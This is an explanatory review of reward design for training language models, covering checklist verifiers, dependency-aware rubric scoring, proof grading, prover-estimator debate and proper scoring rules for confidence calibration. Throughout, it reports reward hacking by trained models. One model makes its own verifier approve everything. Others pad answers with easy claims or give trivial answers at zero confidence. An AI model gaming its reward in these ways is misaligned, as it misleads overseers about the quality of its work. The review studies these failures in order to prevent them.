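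The checklist raised the score by up to 11.1 points. It beat the overall judgment with the smaller verifier but not with the larger one, as one would expect if it mainly reduces noise. Checklist quality also mattered. After 200 training steps with the smaller verifier, the model scored 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, and 75.1% with those written by the untrained Command model.

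Averaging suits IFEval. A requirement to write three bullet points has little to do with a ban on the word "travel", so failing one doesn't make meeting the other worthless.

### When the model marks its own checklist

Dash and colleagues also tried using one model as both writer and verifier. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. An external verifier stays fixed, so a model can raise its reward only by writing answers that the verifier scores higher. When the writer and verifier share parameters, training can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse" because the verifier eventually approves almost everything.

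The stabilized version, Soft-SVeRL, also trains the model as a verifier, using labelled examples and the model's own recent answers. It penalizes "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole. With eight votes per item, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain compared with training on an external verifier.

Soft-SVeRL also reduces partial credit. An answer that passes every item earns 1, and any other answer earns β times the share of items it passes. If β were 0.5, an answer that passed five of six items would earn 0.42 instead of 0.83. This widens the gap between a complete answer and a near miss, but it still treats all items alike.

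### Linking the criteria that depend on each other

A more selective approach is to record which criteria depend on which. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "false credit propagation" to describe a criterion adding or subtracting marks when the condition that makes it relevant is missing. This can happen even if the verifier judges every criterion correctly. The paper's method, GEAR, links a "parent" criterion to a "child" criterion that depends on it. Each type of link has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's score that is kept if the parent fails completely.

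| Link | λ | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a muscle strain from football | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that the potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
| Activation | 0 | Gives clinical advice | Omits a note of uncertainty (a penalty) |

Activation links concern conditions in the grader's criteria, not "if" claims made by the model. Before training starts, a language model draws the links from the question and the criteria, without seeing any answers. The grader then works from parents to children. If sᵢ is the verifier's score for criterion i, the adjusted score aᵢ is

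aᵢ = sᵢ × ∏ [aⱼ + (1 − aⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

where the product runs over all the parents j of criterion i. A criterion without parents keeps its original score. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

Suppose the verifier gives a child 0.9, and its only parent, a strong prerequisite, has a probability of 0.3. The child's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.396. With a weak link it would be 0.648, and with an activation link 0.27. If the parent has a weight of 5 and the child a weight of 3, the strong link lowers the total reward from 0.525 to 0.336.

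Doubt also passes down a chain of dependent criteria. If the child with 0.396 is a strong prerequisite for a criterion scored 0.8, that criterion's score drops to 0.41. GEAR assumes that errors pass only from parent to child along the links, and that they can only lower a score.

Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover conclusions with alternative sources of support. Suppose two sources each independently support a conclusion, and both count as strong prerequisites for it. If one source fails, the conclusion keeps only a fifth of its score, even though the other source is enough to support it.

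Activation links can also create a loophole. In one example from the instructions for drawing links, "Mentions the patient is pregnant" is the parent of a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Under the formula, an answer that recommends such a drug to a pregnant patient escapes the penalty if it never mentions the pregnancy. This incentive is inferred from the formula rather than observed in training. A safer link would depend on the user's situation, which the answer can't change.

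### Why a hard gate did worse than no gate

Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with two simpler rules: flat scoring, which ignores the links, and hard gating, which removes the child's entire score if the parent fails a yes-or-no check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each rule and tested it on 500 health questions and on sets of writing and legal tasks. In the table, "leaked" is the average credit or penalty that remained when the parent failed, as a share of the total positive weight. "Kept" is the share of the child's score that remained when both parent and child passed.

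| Rule | HealthBench-500 | Average of three tests | Leaked | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 56.7 | 66.4 | 0.092 | 100% |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 64.0 | 0 | 19% |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 72.6 | 0.003 | 27% |

Hard gating stopped all the leaks but also removed most of the credit that answers had earned. One mistaken "no" on a parent claim removes the credit for every claim that depends on it. A softer rule leaves some credit for the model to learn from when the verifier is wrong.

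GEAR's 27% is surprisingly low, because the formula keeps at least half of a child's score for each link to a parent whose adjusted score is at least 0.5. Many of these children must also have lost credit through a second parent, or a criterion further up the chain must have reduced their parent's own score. In a separate check on 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% and hard gating kept 23%.

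The choice of links also mattered. Placing the same number of links at random gave a HealthBench score of 55.8, slightly worse than flat scoring. Writing each condition into the text of the child criterion, without changing the formula, produced a little over half of GEAR's gain, raising the three-test average to 69.9.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion, since it found that a strict rule helped. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions using a weighted sum of criteria. The model's score for coverage of the HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer advised calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters. A weighted sum lets a model make up for a missed decision with easier,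 less important advice.

The remedy was to sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if all its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care. With these changes, coverage reached 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss.

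The two results are compatible because the strict rules work differently. Lv and colleagues' hard gate combines separate verdicts, so errors accumulate. If a verifier recognizes each satisfied criterion 87% of the time, it passes five satisfied criteria together only half the time. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the verifier gives one verdict on the whole group of criteria. The tests also differ, because the physicians' criteria specifically penalize burying the main advice.

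However, grouping gives the model the least incentive to improve in the areas where it does worst. If the criteria are independent, making one of them more likely to hold raises the expected reward by the increase in its probability, multiplied by the group's share of the weight and the probability that all the others hold. For a group of three criteria with 30% of the weight, if two have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a ten-percentage-point improvement in the third adds 0.0135 to the expected reward. If those two have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the same improvement adds only 0.0015.

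A strict gate is safer when a program can check the essential criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an answer zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. They used programs for as many checks as possible when training a model to answer questions about images. The model's average score over 15 tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, depending on the training data, than with a reward for the final answer alone. The method changed several things at once, so this result doesn't show that the gate caused the gain.

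### What to do after the first mistake

Arguments are compound claims whose parts depend on each other in order. Suppose a model reasons as follows about a bridge that really opened in 1931 and closed in 1961:

1. The bridge opened in 1932.
2. It closed in 1961.
3. It was therefore in service for 29 years.

Step 1 is false and step 2 is true. Step 3 has correct arithmetic but a false conclusion, and researchers have handled such steps in different ways.

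| Approach | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Discarded | Discarded |
| Trace each step's premises | Correct | Inherited error |
| Ask whether the step uses the error | Correct | Incorrect |

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) stops at the first error. This avoids deciding what "correct" means after that point, but it also discards sound steps such as step 2. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) records which earlier steps each step relies on, so an error affects only the steps built on it. It labels step 3 an "accumulation error", which it distinguishes from a mistake in the step itself.

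*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a step wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but a step that only restates the error can still count as correct. The label for a wrong step also records the original cause. For example, if a calculation is wrong because it relies on an incorrect date from an earlier step, the label records a carried-forward date error, not bad arithmetic.

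If a reward model deducts a mark for every inherited error, a wrong date followed by five conclusions drawn from it loses six marks. The model being graded could lose fewer marks by drawing fewer conclusions, even if its reasoning is sound. If inherited errors lose nothing, a long argument from a false premise scores almost as well as a correct one. Recording the root cause lets the grader deduct for the mistake once while still marking the final answer wrong.

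### Partial marks for proofs

Mathematics competitions deal with answers whose parts depend on one another by writing a marking scheme for each problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a collection of 435 proofs that language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, using schemes drafted by a language model.

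One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its grading scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials lack the same power of x, and 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients. The last 2 points are for proving a supporting lemma that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots.

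The scheme also sets caps. A proof that stops after the second stage can earn at most 3 points, and one with a flawed lemma at most 5. These caps mostly match the totals a proof would get anyway after losing the points for the missing parts, so most errors lose points only for their own stage. This is reasonable for the lemma, which is a general result that can be proved even if the rest of the argument fails. Merely stating a theorem earns nothing. Experts who reviewed early drafts of the schemes said the biggest problem was credit for stating a lemma without proving it or showing why it mattered. A model trained on a scheme that gives such credit could gain points by listing relevant lemmas.

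Ma and colleagues then built an automatic grader, ProofGrader, from OpenAI's o3 model, the marking scheme and a reference solution. The median of five runs differed from the experts' marks by 0.93 points on average. To test whether partial marks are useful, the researchers had graders choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points by the experts' marks, compared with 2.48 for a grader that judged each proof only as correct or incorrect and so couldn't rank failed proofs by how close they came. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert mark would have averaged 4.62.

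Ma and colleagues describe on a conference poster a proof for a 2025 Olympiad problem that experts gave 6 of 7 points. A yes-or-no grader gave it 0 because of one incorrect inequality and one false supporting claim. They also report that another team used ProofGrader's marking method as the reward for training QED-Nano, a small proof-writing model.

ProofGrader's mistakes often came from misjudging how much of a proof an error affected. It sometimes gave high marks to a proof that matched the structure of the marking scheme but had false central claims, or treated a fatal error as a minor gap. In other cases it deducted marks twice for one flaw, or penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof.

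### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

A grader may also know that an argument has a faulty step but be unable to find it. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a model claims that such a number *is* prime, splits the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these ten sub-claims is false, but finding it may be too hard for any computer. A grader that checked one sub-claim at random would probably find nothing wrong, and one that averaged all ten would give 0.9 to an argument with a false conclusion.

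This trick is a known weakness of AI debate, a proposed training method in which two models argue and a person judges the result. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a version in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that it is true. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims. The estimator then assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, and the prover chooses one of them for the next round. In each round, the prover earns

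multiplier × direction × (new value − earlier probability)

The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The new value is 1 if the main claim holds when the sub-claims are drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities, and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round, the new value is a person's judgment instead. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the estimator gave the main claim a probability of 0.4, but its probabilities for the sub-claims imply 0.7 for it. A prover who says "too low" earns 0.3 times the multiplier on average. The estimator therefore has to keep its probabilities consistent from one round to the next.

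In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the ten sub-claims a 90% probability and still give the conclusion a probability of zero, because it assigns probabilities to combinations of sub-claims and allows only those with exactly one false sub-claim. If it treated the sub-claims as independent, the conclusion's probability would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Whichever range the prover chooses, the estimator's probability is probably off by only 0.1, so the prover gains little by hiding the flaw.

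The method works for a correct argument only if small doubts about its parts can't overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number ρ. If each sub-claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of changing must be at most ρε. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 15 of those 60 at random would always remove the majority. Each favourable study would have a 1/4 chance of being overturned, so ε is 1/4 and ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false.

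Under these assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always get an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the argument is split. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep a prover's average reward close to that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Stability is needed only for honest provers to win. The method may reject a correct but fragile argument because it can't tell such an argument from a false one.

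Fragile arguments also slow training. The number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ. With d = 3, that is 64 for ρ = 4 and 1,000 for ρ = 10. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each round, so each round can have only a few.

These are mathematical results, and the paper reports no training experiment. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future system might require models to give machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims, where one wrong step can ruin the result, and have them debate claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

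## Paying for stated probabilities with proper scoring rules

In prover-estimator debate, a second model assigns probabilities to the claims. A grader can also ask the answering model for its own probabilities. The model might write "The main span is 412 metres long (40%)", and its score would depend on both the stated probability and whether the claim is true. The grader needs a scoring rule under which the model can't raise its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

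### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Let p be the probability the model assigns to a claim, q the probability it states, and a the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. A scoring rule turns q and a into a score. The rule is proper if, for every p, stating q = p gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other q gives a worse expected score.

The Brier score, (q − a)², is a penalty, so lower is better. Its expected value is

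p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the rule is strictly proper. For the claim about the span, p is 0.4, and the honest report of 40% has an expected penalty of 0.24. Stating 90% raises the penalty to 0.49, and stating 0% raises it to 0.40.

For a stated probability q, the logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. If the claim is true with probability p, the slope of the expected penalty in q is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q. This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected penalty is lowest at q = p.

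The spherical rule, under which higher scores are better, gives q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if the claim is true and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if it is false. The expected score is the dot product of the vector (p, 1 − p) and the unit vector in the direction of (q, 1 − q). It is largest when the two vectors point the same way, which again means q = p.

The rules differ in how they treat confident mistakes. These are the penalties for a false claim, with the spherical score subtracted from 1 to make it a penalty:

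| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

The Brier and spherical penalties never exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

### A linear rule rewards exaggeration

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a logarithmic scoring rule and a linear alternative that may seem simpler. In its method, a model answers 50 multiple-choice questions, states its confidence in each answer and receives a score. It then reads the record of this round before answering new questions. The main version uses the logarithmic rule. The linear rule awards c − 1/k points for a right answer and deducts the same amount for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence and k is the number of choices.

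Fang and colleagues call the linear rule strictly proper, but it fails the definition. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(c − 1/k) − (1 − p)(c − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(c − 1/k)

The expected score is a straight line in c. If p is above 0.5, the line slopes up and the best report is the highest allowed, 99% in this game. If p is below 0.5, the best report is the lowest allowed, 25% with four choices. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.18 points for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 99%, so the rule is not proper.

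In the experiment, the choice of rule made little difference. The logarithmic rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, but its average calibration error was only 0.011 lower. The model saw its scores only as text and was not trained to raise them, so the result is weak evidence of how the rules would compare in training, where the incentive to exaggerate would matter more.

### Paying for correctness as well as confidence

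*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes strictly proper rules as the standard way to train a model towards calibration. Used alone, however, they can reward a wrong answer when the model also chooses the answer. The expected Brier penalty for honestly stating a probability p is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is either 0 or 1. A model asked about the span could give a wrong answer such as "three metres", state 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

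In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model already trained to answer correctly and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

Their remedy, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a point for a correct answer:

reward = a − (q − a)²

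If a model honestly states its confidence p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its real confidence. For the span, "412 metres (40%)" has an expected reward of 0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% gets 0.

This works because the Brier penalty is bounded. At low confidence, a right answer has a larger penalty than a wrong one, and the reward for being right has to cover the difference. If that reward is λ and the penalty is S(q, a), the honest expected reward never falls as p rises if

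S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic rule, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward is enough. With λ = 1 and the logarithmic penalty, the honest answer about the span has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, so the deliberately wrong answer would be better.

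Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make many answers uncertain. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

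| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tests, its calibration error was less than half that of the model trained with the correctness reward, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by 21 points on average. The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

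A low calibration error can also be a coincidence. The correctness-trained model's confidence barely varied from question to question, and it stated 85% to 100% on nearly everything. This made it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time.

### When the calibration penalty is too large

The researchers also tried the logarithmic penalty. In a toy task, the model had to guess the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities, and could give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave that answer nearly every time and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, though, the logarithmic penalty did not lead to this behavior, and accuracy was 59.5%.

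Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the problem on ordinary datasets too. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 3B on their own version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
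| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The penalty must be small compared with the reward for being right, as well as bounded. Doubling the Brier penalty makes the expected reward for honestly reporting a confidence of p equal to p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. With the logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is negative below about 0.65. In both cases the model gains by giving up on the questions it finds hard, and accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on those questions. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

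The amount of damage depends on the data. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the original HotpotQA, with no relevant paragraphs missing, accuracy hardly changed. Lowering the weight of the logarithmic penalty to about 0.19 also prevented the damage, because answering honestly is then worthwhile at all but the very lowest probabilities.

Tan and colleagues connect these rewards to the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero. The same answer can be graded at every threshold t from 0 to 1, counting it as an abstention wherever t is above the model's stated confidence c. Adding up the scores, with a non-negative weight w(t) on each threshold, gives a proper rule under which the model never gains by giving a deliberately wrong answer. With w(t)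 = 2(1 − t), the total is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR is therefore Kalai and colleagues' scheme averaged over all thresholds, with more weight on the low ones.

Other weights give rules that are also proper but penalize errors more in one direction than the other. The Brier penalty is symmetric, so a model that is 70% sure loses 0.04 on average by stating either 50% or 90%. One alternative gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Under that rule, the same model loses about 0.05 by stating 50% and 0.13 by stating 90%. In training, rules that penalize overstatement more tended to produce less overconfident models. But the c + ln(1 − c) rule also reduced accuracy on the easier mathematics problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, although in theory it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly.

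### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

The danger of deliberately wrong answers disappears if the grader chooses the claim. A model asked for the probability that a named candidate will win an election can't substitute an easier question, so the grader doesn't need to reward correctness separately.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five strictly proper rules. They built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events and gave the model only information from before a cutoff date. For each rule, they trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps on 7,076 of the questions and tested it on the other 965. Two of the rules belong to the beta family, which can concentrate the penalty on part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near 50%.

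In the table, the ranking score is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
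| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Since 28.5% of the test events happened, stating 28.5% every time would give a Brier score of 0.204. Training with any of the five rewards improved on the untrained model, and four gave very similar results. The table shows one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues ran the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each, the average ranking scores were identical, but the logarithmic version still had a lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.066).

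A statistical model of the errors showed a more stable difference. Training on the Brier score produced forecasts that were more informative about the outcomes, while training on the logarithmic score produced forecasts with less bias and random variation. A developer who averages many forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier version, since averaging removes much of the random variation. One who acts on single forecasts might prefer the logarithmic version. Both preferences are tentative because the experiment covered only one model and one set of questions.

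The training algorithm can also undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Group Relative Policy Optimization usually divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left out this step because it changes the scale of the rewards from one group to the next.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.08. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast is better by 0.32. On average, the 70% forecast is better by 0.04. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases, so only how often each forecast scores better matters. The 90% forecast scores better 70% of the time, so training would push the model towards overconfidence.

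### Separate and joint probabilities

For a compound claim, the grader has to choose which probabilities to ask for. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability to "Clara Voss designed the bridge" and the same to "The city paid for it." The probability that both are true could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how errors in the two claims are related.

| How the errors are related | Both true | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
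|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one claim is false | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The claims are independent | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Both are true or both are false | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The last row would fit a model that partly recalls both facts from the same article but is unsure whether the article was about this bridge. Scoring the two claims separately gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 for each in all three cases. This method elicits a probability for each claim but not how the claims depend on each other. A user who needs both facts to be right therefore can't tell whether the chance of that is 40% or 70%.

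Scoring the conjunction elicits its joint probability, but doesn't show which part is doubtful. A value of 0.49 could come from two independent claims at 0.7 each, or from one at 0.98 and one at 0.5.

To elicit everything, the grader can ask for the probability of each combination of true and false parts. The Brier score extends to this case by adding up the squared differences over all the combinations. If the model believes pᵢ and states qᵢ for combination i, the expected penalty is

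Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + 1 − Σpᵢ²

Only the first sum depends on the report, so this rule is strictly proper too. If the claims are either both true or both false and the model reports them as independent, all four reported probabilities are off by 0.21 and the expected penalty rises by 0.18. Scoring the claims separately would not penalize this mistake.

The cost grows quickly, because n claims have 2ⁿ combinations. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the model has to state 2ⁿ − 1 numbers: 3 for two claims, 15 for four, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. For two claims, the separate probabilities and the joint one already determine all the rest. For longer answers, a cheap compromise is to ask for each claim's probability and one more for the whole answer being right. (A grader can also score the probability of one part given another, as it would for the bridge forecast.)

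Models don't reliably keep related probabilities consistent, even after training with a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer. Only one could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 1. After RLCR training, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, but still closer to 1 than after training on correctness alone. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence over interdependent claims as an open research direction.

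### Properness does not decide which claims to make

A proper rule makes honesty the best policy for each claim that the model has already chosen. It doesn't make useful claims the best choice. The honest expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so it depends on how certain the claim is:

| Claim | Probability | Honest Brier penalty | Honest RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges carry traffic | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
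| It is a suspension bridge | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| It opened in 1931 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Clara Voss designed it | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| The main span is 412 metres long | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

If the grader averages the Brier penalty over the claims, the expected penalty for the four facts about the bridge is 0.147. Adding four platitudes at 99% lowers it to 0.078, although the model's knowledge and honesty haven't changed. If the grader adds up the penalties instead, every uncertain claim raises the total, so the model scores best by making no claims.

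The RLCR reward has the opposite problem when summed over the claims in an answer. A claim with probability p of being true has an expected reward of p² if the model states that probability honestly, so even a claim with a 10% chance of being true adds 0.01 on average. The model could therefore raise its total by listing every guess it can think of with an honest probability. Averaging the reward over claims would bring back the preference for near-certain claims. These incentives are inferred from the formulas, because the RLCR experiments gave each question a single answer and so didn't test them.

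Honest probability labels make guesses less harmful, because a reader can ignore a claim marked 10%. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes. A grader that rewards stated probabilities still needs a separate way to reward relevance and detail, such as a list of facts the answer should cover.

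### Training confidence in long answers

The first work on long answers had models express uncertainty in words. Linguistic calibration, a 2024 method, used reinforcement learning to train models to include phrases such as "I believe" in their answers, so that readers could make better decisions. These phrases read naturally but are hard for a program to extract and score.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compared each sentence with web search results and gave it a factuality score on the same scale. The main part of the reward was a logarithmic score for how closely the two numbers matched, averaged over the sentences. Zhang and colleagues found that the logarithmic reward gave better calibration than linear or quadratic ones.

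Their code raises the rescaled logarithmic score to the power 1.5 to exaggerate the differences between good and bad reports. This makes the rule slightly improper. A model that is 90% sure of a true-or-false claim would get its best expected score by stating about 92%. The shift will rarely matter on a scale with only eleven steps, but it shows that a developer who reshapes a proper score can lose its guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy.

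In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned confidences to fixed texts about subjects people had raised in chatbot conversations. Imitation training alone gave a Brier score of 0.091 and a calibration error of 0.152. Reinforcement learning lowered these to 0.057 and 0.025. The untrained model already had a fairly low calibration error of 0.060, but its confidence was almost unrelated to the sentences' accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.09 that rose to 0.57 after training.

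Training barely changed how factual the model's own answers were. Their average factuality was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after, and their length stayed about the same. The method labels false sentences but doesn't remove them. For example, in an answer about Stiff Person Syndrome, a version of the model trained on preference pairs gave 2 out of 10 to the false statement that doctors treat the condition with antibiotics.

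The labels can also conflict. In an answer about the *Daubert* case, in which the US Supreme Court set the standard for expert scientific testimony, the model gave 8 out of 10 to the false claim that the ruling required a panel of court-appointed scientists to evaluate such evidence. Three sentences later, it gave 10 out of 10 to the correct statement that the trial judge acts as gatekeeper. The reward scores each sentence separately, so it does not penalize the contradiction itself.

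Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, wanted to improve both the accuracy of a model's claims and the confidence it states in them. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasons about the question and then lists atomic claims, each with a probability. They first tried a single reward that summed, for each claim, a point if it was true, 1 minus its Brier penalty, and a fixed penalty ε. The model became overconfident, with about 95% of its stated probabilities above 0.9.

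They give two reasons. First, as the model improved, most of its claims were true, so high confidence was usually right. Second, the reward covered the whole answer, and differences between answers came mostly from which claims they contained. Suppose one answer states 70% for claims that are 70% likely to be true, and another states 80% for claims that are 95% likely. The expected Brier penalty per claim is 0.21 for the first answer and 0.07 for the second, so training would favour the second answer, including its inaccurate probabilities.

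The combined reward also weakens the protection against padding. Liu and Wang set ε to 0.6 in their main experiments. Without the Brier term, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's probability of being true is above 0.6. With the Brier term, a claim honestly labelled with probability p adds 0.4 + p² on average, so even a claim that is certain to be false raises the reward by 0.4 if it is labelled 0%. Separate checks for relevance and verifiability limit this padding.

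CURE trains confidence and factuality in separate stages. In the confidence stage, the model learns from pairs of outputs that contain the same claims but different probabilities, so the choice of claims can't affect the comparison. In the later factuality stage, the reward is the number of true claims minus 0.6 times the total number of claims, and the update skips the words and numbers that express confidence. In these results on FactBench, a set of questions from real users, the ranking score is now the chance that a true claim received a higher probability than a false one.

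| Training | True claims | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either approach | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Combined reward, best version | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Separate stages (CURE) | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

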